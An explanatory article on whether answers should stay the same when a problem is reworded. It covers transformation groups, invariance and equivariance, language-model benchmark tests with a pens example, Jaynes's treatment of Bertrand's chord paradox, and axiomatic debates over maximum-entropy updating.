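# Invariance of Reasoning to Irrelevant Reformulations of a Problem

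## What does it mean for an answer to be invariant under reformulation?

A problem can usually be stated in more than one way. An answer is invariant under reformulation if it stays the same whichever statement the reasoner receives. The reasoner may be a person, a computer program or an idealised agent in a theory of rational choice.

The idea of invariance comes from geometry and physics. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so mathematicians call it symmetric under that turn. They later extended symmetry from figures to equations and other abstract objects, and it now means "invariance under a specified group of transformations" (*Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). In the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed invariance as a principle of rational decision (Højer, 2025, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*).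 More recently, computer scientists have used it to test language models. In an early attempt, Imani and Palangi (2024, *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models*) checked whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still added up a list of numbers correctly after the list was reordered or padded with zeros.

### A problem about pens

Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5, so she has 7 left. Here is that problem with six edits.

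| Edit | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anna starts with 3 boxes of 4 pens. Anna gives away 5 pens. How many pens does Anna have left? | 7 |
| Renaming | Maria starts with 3 boxes of 4 pens. Maria gives away 5 pens. How many pens does Maria have left? | 7 |
| Reordering | Anna gives away 5 pens. Anna starts with 3 boxes of 4 pens. How many pens does Anna have left? | 7 |
| Paraphrase | Anna owns three packs, each holding four pens. How many pens remain once she has handed five pens to friends? | 7 |
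| Idle detail | The original, plus: Two of the pens are shorter than the rest. | 7 |
| New number | The original, with 6 pens in each box. | 13 |
| Impossible version | The original, but Anna gives away 15 pens. | No number is correct |

The renaming, the reordering and the paraphrase are surface changes, which leave the correct answer and the reasons for it unchanged. The remark about short pens is a distractor, which is added information that nobody needs to find the answer. Putting 6 pens in each box is a content change because it alters the information given in the problem, so the answer should change too. Letting Anna give away 15 pens is also a content change, and since she has only 12, a good response points out the mistake.

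In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) also lengthened problems with explanations, trimmed them to the essentials, and presented them as exam questions or business tasks.

### Language models and benchmarks

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, software repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. For the pens, a very short chain would be "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7".

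Højer points out that training these models to predict text does not force them to treat logically equivalent texts alike. They learn whatever invariance they have from regularities in their training data, so finding out whether they have enough requires testing.

Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, and scored by the share they get right. Atta-Duncan (2026) observes in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* that most benchmarks contain each problem in only one wording. Scores on these benchmarks therefore don't measure how a model would have done if the problems had been worded differently.

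### Transformations, orbits and equivalence classes

A transformation is a rule that turns one statement into another. If x is the original pens problem and g is a transformation, then g·x is the rewritten problem. Let n be the rule that swaps the names Anna and Maria everywhere, and let r be the rule that swaps the two facts. The four rules e, n, r and nr form a transformation group, where e changes nothing and nr makes both swaps.

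For a set of transformations to be a group it has to meet four conditions, which Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, set out:

- Doing one transformation after another gives a transformation that is already in the set. Doing n and then r gives nr.
- When three transformations follow each other, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first.
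- The set contains a transformation that changes nothing, here e.
- Every transformation has an inverse in the set that undoes it. Exchanging the names twice restores the original, so n is its own inverse.

The orbit of a statement is the set of statements the group can turn it into. For the pens problem and this group, the orbit has four members, because the owner can be Anna or Maria and either the boxes or the gift can come first. Orbits can be much larger. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, study questions about networks of numbered points, where the numbering is arbitrary. A network of 20 points can be numbered in about 2 × 10^18 ways. Experimenters test only a sample from an orbit of that size.

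The conditions on a group also make "the same problem" a consistent notion. The group contains the identity e, so every statement is the same problem as itself. Every transformation has an inverse, so if A is the same problem as B, then B is the same problem as A. Composing two transformations gives another in the group, so if A is the same problem as B and B is the same problem as C, then A is the same problem as C. This relation therefore puts each statement in exactly one equivalence class, and these classes are the orbits of the group.

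Paraphrase fits this scheme badly because there is no fixed rule for rewording a sentence, let alone one with an exact inverse, and in some domains many legitimate rewrites lose information and so cannot be reversed. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) starts from equivalence classes instead of a group. It divides the inputs into classes by whatever rule of sameness suits the task, then requires consistent outputs within each class.

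### Invariance and equivariance

Now let f be the reasoner, so that f(x) is its answer to the statement x. The reasoner is invariant under a group G if

f(g·x) = f(x) for every transformation g in G and every statement x.

An invariant f gives the same answer to every problem in an orbit. Its answers should still differ between some orbits, since the version with 6 pens in a box is in a different orbit and has a different answer.

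The definition depends on G as well as f, so calling a reasoner "invariant" is incomplete without naming the transformations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this point about the internal activity of neural networks in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but it applies here too: the larger the group, the fewer things stay invariant under it. If G included a rule that changes 4 pens a box to 6, the correct answer would vary within a single orbit, and no sound reasoner could be invariant. Tahmasebi and Weber exclude such cases by requiring that y*(g·x) = y*(x), where y* is the correct answer. This requirement still allows transformations that change the facts of the problem but not its answer. For example, Anna also ends up with 7 pens if she has 4 boxes of 3.

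Sometimes the answer ought to change when the statement does, even though the problem is the same. Give the pens problem four options: A is 5, B is 7, C is 12 and D is 13. The right letter is B. Now shuffle the options so that A is 7, B is 13, C is 5 and D is 12. The right letter is now A, and a reasoner that sticks to B has just chosen 13 pens. The appropriate requirement here is equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

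Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question and then answering must give the same result as answering first and then relabelling the answer by the same shuffle. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, where rotating the board should rotate the completed grid in the same way. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the answer unchanged. For example, if the answer to a word problem about Anna is 7, it should still be 7 when she is renamed Maria.

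Confusing the two can ruin a measurement. Tahmasebi and Weber gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 500 school science questions with four options each. They asked each question with the options in 16 shuffled orders and took a majority vote. When they translated each chosen letter back to the original order before counting, the vote was right on 94.6% of questions. When they counted the raw letters, it was right on 24.4%, about what guessing would achieve. The model's answers were the same in both counts, but shuffling had moved the options between letters, so votes for the same letter could be votes for different options.

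### Four things that might stay the same

So far f(x) has been a single answer. A language model's output also includes written steps and can differ from one run to the next. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* allows "the same output" to mean the same string, meaning, answer or distribution. For reasoning problems, it helps to distinguish four things that could stay the same: the final answer, the probability of a correct answer, the full distribution of answers, and the written reasoning.

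The final answer is the obvious thing to compare across reformulations, and it is enough for a reasoner that always responds to a given text in the same way. Most language models can respond differently to the same text because software draws their tokens at random. Bloem-Reddy and Teh show how to write the output of such a system as f(η, x), where x is the statement and η is a random draw independent of it. Comparing one answer to x with one answer to its reformulation g·x therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the draw.

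Random variation in a reasoner's answers can easily look like an effect of rewording. If a reasoner solves the pens problem 80% of the time, whether the owner is Anna or Maria, and answers each version once, the chance that exactly one answer is right is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. An observer who saw only those two answers could blame the name, though it has no effect. For this reason de Zarzà and colleagues included an "identity" rewrite, which leaves the original text unchanged and shows how much the answers vary without any rewording.

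Software can also take the likeliest token every time, which removes most of the randomness, though perhaps not all of it. Atta-Duncan repeated ten prompts under such settings, and one model changed one answer from 33.79 to 33.7925. But comparing single answers is a crude way to measure the effect of a rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of "7" from 51% to 49% and "17" gains the difference, the likeliest answer changes even though the probabilities barely moved. If the probability of "7" drops from 95% to 55%, the likeliest answer stays the same despite the much larger effect.

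The probabilistic versions avoid this. The weaker one requires only that a correct answer be equally likely for every statement in an equivalence class. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) call this success invariance in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* They study models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

A stronger version requires the full distribution of answers to stay the same. Suppose a reasoner gives 7 with probability 80% on both the original and the reordered pens problem. On the original, its errors are all 17, because it adds the 5 pens to the 12. On the reordered version, its errors are all 12, because it overlooks the gift. Success invariance holds even though the distributions differ. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants correct answers, but it shows someone studying how the reasoner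 works that the order of the facts affects it. Exact equality is a demanding standard for any trained system, so Højer proposes letting the two distributions differ by at most some small ε in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. In the example, the distance is 0.2.

Højer applies this tolerance to the model's next token, which is too strict for some rewrites. A model working on Maria's pens should write "Maria" where it would have written "Anna". For written text, the distribution should be equivariant, with the names in the text changing along with the names in the problem. Olejniczak and colleagues define a condition of this form, which they call proof equivariance. If a proof step turns one theorem into another, proofs of the first that begin with that step should continue with the same probabilities as proofs of the second.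 They found that the leading models that write a whole proof in one go satisfy neither this nor success invariance. They pursued success invariance because building proof equivariance into such models would require severe changes to the models' design.

The written reasoning is the hardest to hold fixed, and probably no one should want it fixed word for word. The pens problem can be solved by multiplying 3 by 4 and subtracting 5, or by removing one full box and one more pen, which leaves 4 + 3. Both methods are sound, so a reasoner that switches between them when the wording changes has made no mistake. De Zarzà and colleagues therefore treat an output as a final answer paired with a reasoning trace, and score how similar the traces are instead of requiring a match.

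### Invariance without correctness

A reasoner that answers "7" to everything is perfectly invariant on the pens problem under renaming, reordering, paraphrase and idle detail, by all of the standards above, and it is right each time. But it also answers "7" when the boxes hold 6 pens or when Anna gives away 15, although these changes alter the correct answer. A reasoner that always answers "13" is just as invariant and gets the original problem wrong in every wording, which illustrates the point by Hong and colleagues that "an equivariant model may be consistently wrong".

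A reasoner that answers every statement in an orbit correctly is invariant on that orbit, but an invariant reasoner may give the same wrong answer every time. Atta-Duncan counted consistently right and consistently wrong answers separately in 3,600 word problems that expressed one quantity in different ways, for example as 3/4 of a litre and as 0.75 litres. Each of the five systems he tested gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem in at most 0.3% of cases. However, the 3,600 problems were easy, and the systems solved at least 97% of them in their standard wording.

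Models behave more like the constant reasoner, which gives the same answer to every problem, when tasks are harder. Tahmasebi and Weber asked four models whether small networks contained a closed loop. All four leaned towards "yes" on networks that had none, however the points were numbered. Single answers were wrongly "yes" on 48% of the loop-free networks, and a majority vote across many numberings was wrong on 62%, because voting amplifies an error that most of the numberings share.

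A model's accuracy can stay about the same even when its answers are not invariant. Hong and colleagues renamed the variables in a set of competition mathematics problems and gave both versions to LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%. But renaming turned correct answers into wrong ones on 8.1% of all the problems, more than a quarter of those the model had originally solved, and wrong answers into correct ones on another 9.8%.

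## Why should equivalent problems get the same answer?

The simplest reason is that equivalent problems have the same correct answer, so a reasoner that answers them differently must be wrong at least once. The correct answer to both the pens problem and its reordered version is 7. If a reasoner answers 7 to one and 17 to the other, an observer can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which. If a reasoner's answers to two wordings differ on 10% of a set of problems, its error rates on the two wordings must add up to at least 10%, so its error rate averaged across the two wordings is at least 5%.

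Variation is therefore a sign of error, but not itself an error. If the correct answer is 7, a reasoner that answers 7 to one version of the problem and 13 to another has made one mistake. Answering 13 to both would be consistent, but it would be two mistakes.

The argument does not apply to questions with no single right answer. Both 11 and 13 are correct replies to "Name a prime number above 10", so a reasoner that gives 11 to one wording and 13 to another has made no mistake. Choices pose a similar problem, because the best option depends on what the chooser wants. Description invariance, the norm that preferences should not change with how the options are described, therefore needs a separate defence.

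Probabilities are an intermediate case. Neither rain nor dry weather proves a 60% forecast of rain false. Suppose a forecaster says 60% when asked in one wording and 80% when asked about the same rain in another. Score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The two forecasts together score 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 if it rains and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 if it stays dry. Saying 70% both times would have scored 0.18 or 0.98, which is better in both cases. Replacing any two unequal forecasts of one event with their average improves the total score in the same way. So the forecasts should agree, although this argument doesn't show which number they should agree on.

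### Equal information, equal probabilities

The physicist Edwin Jaynes wanted to settle the number as well. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he started from the consistency rule that someone who has the same state of knowledge in two problems must assign the same probabilities in both. Otherwise, the difference would have to come from something other than knowledge. The rule is broader than the point about forecasts, because the two problems may concern different events.

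An older rule, which John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference, gives alternatives equal probability when there is no known reason to favour one of them. It works well for card games, but in 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem for which it seems to give several answers. A circle of radius R contains an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is chosen at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle?

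A chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle exactly when its midpoint lies less than half the radius from the circle's centre. The probability of this depends on which quantity one treats as uniformly distributed.

| Quantity with an even spread | Values that make the chord longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the chord and the tangent at one end, from 0° to 180° | 60° to 120° | 1/3 |
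| Distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint, from 0 to R | Less than R/2 | 1/2 |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle's area | Inside a circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Bertrand concluded that the question was ill posed. Jaynes looked at ten authors who had discussed it and found that only Émile Borel preferred a particular answer, though he offered no proof.

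Jaynes proposed being indifferent between problems instead of between events. Bertrand did not say which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on any of these. Jaynes called this the method of transformation groups, because each unspecified circumstance corresponds to a group of changes that must leave the answer unchanged. With cards, nobody specifies the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the probability of a hand must stay the same under all 52! reorderings, and the usual equal probabilities follow.

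### From three symmetries to one half

To make the problem concrete, Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. A straw that crosses the circle marks out a chord. The task is to find f(r, θ), the probability per unit area that the chord's midpoint lies at distance r from the centre, in direction θ.

*Rotation.* Two observers watch the same tosses from directions that differ by an angle α. A midpoint that one records at (r, θ) is at (r, θ − α) for the other. If their densities are f and g, then f(r, θ) = g(r, θ − α), however the straws fall. The observers have the same knowledge, so by the rule of consistency f and g are the same function. Therefore f(r, θ) = f(r, θ − α) for every α, and f depends only on r. The arguments for the other symmetries also combine an equation that translates between two descriptions, which is always true, with one that expresses the observers'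 equal knowledge.

*Scaling.* Draw a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. Jaynes wrote the condition as an equation for f, but it is easier to follow with G(t), the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance tR of the centre. A straw that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each. Among the straws that cross the small circle, the share with midpoints within taR of the centre is therefore G(at)/G(a). Someone who sees only the small circle knows just what someone who sees only the large one knows, so this share must also be G(t). Hence

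G(at) = G(a) · G(t).

The only continuous solutions that fit are powers, G(t) = t^q for some positive q, which corresponds to f(r) = q·r^(q−2) / (2πR^q). The answer to Bertrand's question is G(1/2), or (1/2)^q. An even spread of distances has q = 1 and an even spread over the area has q = 2, so both are still possible. An even spread of angles is ruled out because it does not give a power. If straws fell so that the angles were evenly spread on one circle, a third of the chords in that circle would be long, compared with about 48% in a concentric circle half as wide.

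*Translation.* Now slide the circle sideways by a distance b. The straw stays where it is, so the midpoint of its chord moves, and its distance from the centre changes from r to |r − b cos θ|. The observer of the displaced circle has no extra knowledge and must use the same q. The two observers must also give the same set of straws the same probability, which means that for every region of midpoints

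∫ r^(q−1) dr dθ = ∫ |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) dr dθ.

This holds for all regions only if q = 1, when both integrands equal 1. For parallel straws, this is because sliding the circle adds a constant to their distances from its centre, and only an even spread of distances stays the same after such a shift.

With q = 1, the density is f = 1/(2πRr) and the answer is 1/2. The density is proportional to 1/r because rings of equal width get equal probability, but outer rings spread it over more area. Jaynes added that translation invariance alone determines this result. Scale invariance is therefore a check, and if the two had conflicted, he would have concluded that the problem had no solution.

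Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, also tested this by tossing broom straws at a five-inch circle while standing. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fit the prediction. Jaynes argued that any other distribution of straws would produce different chord lengths on different nearby circles, and that someone who cannot reliably hit the circle is unlikely to have enough control to cause such differences.

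The method doesn't always give an answer. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? Spreading probability evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, and spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes could not see how to apply his method here without ambiguity. He suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could respect every invariance at once.

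### Straws, darts and falling sticks

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objected that Jaynes had replaced Bertrand's question about a chord chosen at random with a question about straws. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, took the objection further by showing that invariance under rotation, scaling and translation also leads to Bertrand's other two answers if the chord is chosen in a different way.

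Suppose the experimenter throws darts, each with a straw pinned to it, and turns each straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. When the circle slides sideways by a distance b, the dart stays in place and the chord changes, whereas with Jaynes's straws the line of the chord stayed in place and the midpoint changed. The midpoint's distance from the centre changes from r to √(r² + b² − 2rb cos θ), and invariance now requires r^(q−2) to have the same value at both distances. This holds only if q = 2, which gives a uniform density of 1/(πR²) and the answer 1/4.

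Drory used a spinning needle to get the answer 1/3. The experimenter starts at the centre, walks to the edge in the direction the needle points, and spins again to get the direction of the chord. Two angles describe the chord, and they do not depend on the circle's size or position. The zero point of each angle is arbitrary, so the probability density must stay the same when the two angles are shifted by any independent amounts, and only a uniform density meets this condition. Jaynes had ruled out 1/3 for violating scale invariance, but he had described chords by their midpoints, and the violation does not arise when angles are used.

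Some of Jaynes's defenders replied that tossing straws is the natural procedure because it selects a chord directly, while darts and spinners select points from which someone then has to construct the chord. Drory responded with another experiment, in which he balanced a pointed stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall, so that the stick itself marked the chord. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords (33.9%, close to 1/3) were long. If Jaynes's answer applied to this procedure, about 180 should have been long.

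A better defence of Jaynes starts from a difference that Drory himself notes. A person can toss straws without knowing where the circle is, but has to find the circle before using the spinner. For Jaynes, translation invariance means that a single shower of straws gives the same distribution of chords on two circles in different places, whereas for Drory's spinner it means only that one could repeat the procedure on a circle somewhere else. If "at random" means "without regard to where the circle is", Jaynes's reading is right and the answer is 1/2. But Bertrand did not say he meant this, so the defence adds a condition to his question.

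So the rule of consistency still holds, but Jaynes must give up the claim that Bertrand's wording alone determines which situations leave an observer equally well informed. Drory still thinks the method is useful once someone has specified the procedure. For example, when straws are tossed, nobody selects the midpoints directly, so we can't use the principle of indifference to assign probabilities to them, but we can use the symmetries of the tossing.

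### Consistency as a set of axioms

Jaynes used invariance to choose probabilities at the outset. A related line of work uses it to decide how to revise them. Someone begins with a prior distribution q and then learns something that rules out q and many other distributions. Which of the remaining ones should they adopt? The usual recommendation is the distribution p with the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior,

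D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If q is uniform, this amounts to maximising the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which is the principle of maximum entropy that Jaynes introduced in 1957. But many other formulas also measure how far p is from q, so the choice of this one needs a justification.

In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson required that a method of revising probabilities give consistent results when there are several ways to take the same information into account. They expressed this requirement as four axioms, which *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* (2018) lists. The result must be unique, and it must not depend on the choice of coordinates. It must also be the same whether one handles an independent subset of the possible states separately or along with the rest, and whether one handles two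 independent systems separately or together. Shore and Johnson concluded that minimising the KL divergence is the only method that satisfies all four.

The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink (1995) argued in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* that such uniqueness proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that a wider class of rules, which maximise Rényi entropies, also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements.

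The dispute is over what the axiom about independent systems requires. In a simple example, a third of the people in a town own a bicycle, a quarter own a dog, and the prior gives equal probability to the four combinations of owning and not owning. Minimising the KL divergence gives an estimate that 1/12 of the people own both, which is 1/3 × 1/4, as if the two kinds of ownership were unrelated. Minimising Σ p²/q instead, a rule in Uffink's wider class, gives 1/24. Under that estimate, bicycle owners would be only half as likely to own a dog as the town's population overall, though we have no information about a connection.

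This apparent defect in the rival rule disappears if one knows that the two kinds of ownership are independent and considers only distributions with that property. The rival rule then also gives 1/12, and it gives the same results whether one treats bicycles and dogs separately or together. In *Updating Probabilities*, Caticha and Giffin (2006) distinguish two versions of the axiom. The strong version requires a method to keep systems independent when there is no evidence against independence, and it selects the KL divergence. The weak version only requires a method to be consistent for systems that are known to be independent. When Caticha and Giffin apply it to pairs of identical systems, it leaves a one-parameter family of rules, as Uffink's objection would suggest.

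The choice between the versions depends on whether hearing nothing about a connection leaves someone with the same information as hearing that there is none. Anyone who thinks it does will agree with *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating* that the rival rules introduce biases the data do not contain. Jizba and Korbel (2018) take the other side in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* and derive a one-parameter family of entropies from Shore and Johnson's axioms.

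Others have tried to settle the dispute by adding a requirement, but two reasonable-sounding requirements have led to different answers. Caticha and Giffin accept the weak version but insist on a single rule for all independent systems, and argue that this brings back the logarithm. *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) instead adds the axiom that nobody should be able to infer the family's parameter from a uniform distribution, and arrives at the Rényi entropy.

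### Floors and rooms

A recent attempt goes back to the general idea that reformulating a problem should not change its answer. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, illustrate it with a building whose three floors have four, three and two rooms. The task is to estimate the number of people in every room from incomplete information. Three demands come first:

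- Suppose there are 5 people on the first floor and between 7 and 12 on the other two floors together. If the first figure changes to 7, the estimates for the other floors should stay as they were, because the two facts concern separate parts of the building.
- If the information is only about floor totals, the estimated totals should be the same as if nobody had ever divided the floors into rooms.
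- If nothing is known about the rooms on a floor, the proportions in which one divides the floor's total among them should be the same whether that total is 5 or 7.

Trésor and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions such as continuity, the methods that meet these demands are exactly those that minimise an f-divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p · f(q/p),

where f is a strictly convex function, meaning that its graph curves upwards. They do not have to assume a prior q. It emerges from the third demand as the fixed set of proportions for dividing a total when there is no finer information. These methods also agree with ordinary Bayesian conditioning. On learning that everybody is on the second floor, they keep the prior proportions between that floor's rooms and set the rest of the building to zero.

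Many functions f remain. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives the KL divergence, and f(u) = 1/u gives Σ p²/q, the rule that linked bicycles to dogs. The next requirement is that totals and proportions be estimated separately, even when there is some information about both. Suppose the first room on the second floor is known to hold twice as many people as the other two rooms together, and an unrelated report gives the floor's total. Revising that total from 8 to 12 should not change the estimated proportions between the rooms. For this to hold in general, f must rank the possible proportions in the same order when every count is multiplied by the same number. Only power functions and the logarithm do this, and they produce the α-divergences. These still include the bicycle rule, since 1/u is a power of u.

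A requirement about weighted totals rules out every α-divergence except the KL divergence. Multiplying the number of people in each room by the rent each occupant pays, for example, changes the floor's total from its headcount to its rent. Trésor and colleagues require that, for any positive weights, a method keep information about the total separate from information about how it divides between rooms. Inferences made under different weightings must also agree wherever they cover the same information. Shore and Johnson's system had no axiom about reweighting, and Trésor and colleagues think this is why it left room for Uffink's alternatives.

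Renaming is the most familiar kind of reformulation, but requiring invariance to it is optional here. If exchanging the names of any two rooms must leave the estimates unchanged, the prior has to be uniform, and minimising a divergence becomes maximising an entropy. This requirement is sensible when the names are only labels. If one room is a lecture hall and another is a broom cupboard, the names carry information that a uniform prior would ignore.

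Trésor and colleagues present the whole derivation as the consequence of a single principle, but splitting the building and ignoring its rooms only gets them to the f-divergences. The steps from there to the KL divergence depend on treating further pieces of information as unrelated, and someone who shares Uffink's doubts could reject those steps. The rent example shows why one might hesitate. If ten people occupy two rooms, at 10 per person in one and 20 in the other, a total rent of 120 means that eight people are in the cheaper room and two in the more expensive one, while a total of 150 means that five are in each. Once the headcount is known, the total rent determines the split, so the rent and the split can be unrelated only in problems where the headcount is not fixed. Someone has to recognise whether it is fixed before applying the requirement.

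### The judgement that comes first

All of these arguments depend on a prior judgement about which problems are the same. The argument from truth requires two statements with the same correct answer, Jaynes's rule requires two situations in which the observer knows the same things, and the axioms require two presentations of the same information. Someone who answers 1/2 for tossed straws and 1/4 for darts violates none of these norms, because the procedures are different, but giving those two answers to two descriptions of the same tosses violates Jaynes's rule. To show that a reasoner is inconsistent, a critic therefore has to show that the two statements pose the same problem, and the demand for equal answers cannot establish that. Arithmetic establishes it for Anna's pens, but mathematicians and philosophers still disagree about what would establish it for Bertrand's chord.

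## Which reformulations leave a problem unchanged?

One way to tell a surface change from a content change is to check whether a reader could infer each statement from the other. Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent when all the information in either one can be inferred from the other. "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens" and "Anna has three boxes, each holding four pens" meet this condition. "Anna has 4 boxes of 3 pens" also gives 12 pens, but it isn't equivalent to them because a reader couldn't infer from it that there were 3 boxes. The same check applies to the question, since asking how many pens Anna gave away is a different problem from asking how many she has left.

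Renaming passes this check almost every time and changing the numbers almost never does, but even renaming can go wrong.

### Names, order and notation

Renaming usually leaves a problem unchanged as long as different things keep different names. If Anna has 7 pens and Maria has 3, renaming Anna as Maria leaves one person with two conflicting totals. The same can happen with variables. "There is a number y greater than x" is true for every whole number x, but replacing y with x gives "There is a number x greater than x", which is false. The standard rule, which Olejniczak and colleagues state for a simple formal language, permits a new variable name only if the expression does not already use that name for something else. Some names also carry information. Renaming February as March changes a problem about how many days the month has.

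Reordering facts leaves a problem unchanged when the facts don't depend on each other. If Anna has 12 pens, gives away half and then buys 4, she ends up with 10, but if she buys 4 first and then gives away half, she ends up with 8. Order matters in formal statements too. For the whole numbers, "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but "There is a number larger than every number" is false. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions that exclude such cases. Each variable must have exactly one counterpart of the same type. Two variables may change places only if neither depends on the other and both belong to the same unbroken run of "for every" or of "there is".

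A change of notation leaves a problem unchanged if the new notation can express all the information in the original. Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, gives the example of rewriting "Distance equals average velocity times time" as S = w*T. He contrasts this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube in which either of two faces could be the front. A verbal description can specify which face is in front, but the drawing can't, so a question about the front face can't be answered once the drawing replaces the words.

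Changing units or variables usually changes the answer in a corresponding way, so the requirement is equivariance. In *Reformulation-Contrastive Learning for Mixed Integer Programs*, Bouaneni, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) worked out which of these changes are always safe for mixed-integer linear programs. Solving such a program means finding the best values of several quantities, some of which must be whole numbers, within limits such as x + y ≤ 7. If x is a whole number, substituting x = 10 − y is safe because each whole x corresponds to exactly one whole y. Substituting x = 2y is unsafe if y must also be a whole number, because it excludes every odd value of x.

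### Definitions, paraphrase and translation

Unfolding a definition means replacing a term with what it stands for, so "5 is prime" becomes "5 is greater than 1, and only 1 and 5 divide it". This can change the content if the term has more than one definition. For example, authors disagree about whether 0 is a natural number. Yu and colleagues mention "f is a constant function", which could mean that all values of f agree or that there is a value c that f always takes. These are equivalent for most functions, but if f has no inputs and no possible outputs, its values trivially agree even though no such c exists.

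Unfolding can also solve part of the problem. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) note in *SemantEq* that Lean identifies 1 + 1 = 2 with 2 = 2 by computation alone, but not x + y = z with y + x = z. A solver given 2 = 2 no longer has to do the addition. Olejniczak and colleagues therefore checked their rewrites of competition problems by hand and discarded those that had simplified the algebra. They also discarded needlessly complicated rewrites, such as one that replaced 1 with the factorial of 0.

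Paraphrase has no comparable rules. *Granularity problems*, by the philosophers Bjerring and Schwarz, points out that "I nearly fell" and "I almost fell" mean the same thing. "At most 5 pens" and "fewer than 5 pens" look about as close, but they differ when there are exactly 5. Someone has to judge each case, and researchers often use a language model for this. *FormalRx* (2026) instructs such a judge to overlook differences in names and order, logically equivalent forms, and constraints that the context already implies. Judges do not always agree. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues had a model rewrite mathematics problems and kept the rewrites that one model judged equivalent, but a second judge accepted only 86% of those.

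Translation has the added difficulty that two languages may not make the same distinctions. English has two words for one animal, "woodchuck" and "whistle-pig", but Bjerring and Schwarz note that German has only "Waldmurmeltier". Someone might need to look up whether all woodchucks are whistle-pigs, but in German the question becomes whether all Waldmurmeltiere are Waldmurmeltiere.

### New settings, added details and new numbers

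Moving a problem to another setting can preserve the arithmetic and still change the answer, because readers use what they know about the setting. Thirteen people need 4 taxis if each taxi seats four. A 13-metre rope yields 3 pieces of 4 metres. Thirteen kilograms of flour is enough for 3.25 batches of dough at 4 kilograms a batch. All three problems require dividing 13 by 4, but 3.25 is the answer only to the last one.

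Adding information leaves a problem unchanged if the information is unneeded. For their class of problems, Bouaneni and colleagues proved that a rule for rewriting the limits is safe for every problem only if it keeps each existing limit, apart from rescaling it, and adds only limits that follow from those already there. Given x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 3, adding x + y ≤ 8 is safe, but adding x + y ≤ 6 changes the problem because it excludes x = 4 with y = 3. No similar theorem covers ordinary language. Saying that two of Anna's pens are shorter than the rest seems irrelevant, but saying that two of them no longer write might affect the answer.

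Changing the numbers in a problem changes its content but often leaves the method intact, so it is a useful way to test whether a reasoner has learned a method or memorised an answer. The pens problem has the form a × b − c, and the same calculation works for other values as long as Anna doesn't give away more pens than she has. For other problems, even a small change in a number calls for a different method. For example, anyone can see that 92 is not prime because it is even, but to show that 91 is not prime they have to find 7 × 13.

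### Steps that cannot be undone

Some of these edits do not fit into a transformation group, because every transformation in a group has an inverse. Adding a redundant limit has no inverse among the rules of Bouaneni and colleagues, because none of those rules removes a limit. Transformations in a group must also apply to every statement. Rewriting a + b as b + a applies only to statements that contain a sum, whereas the names Anna and Maria can be exchanged in any text.

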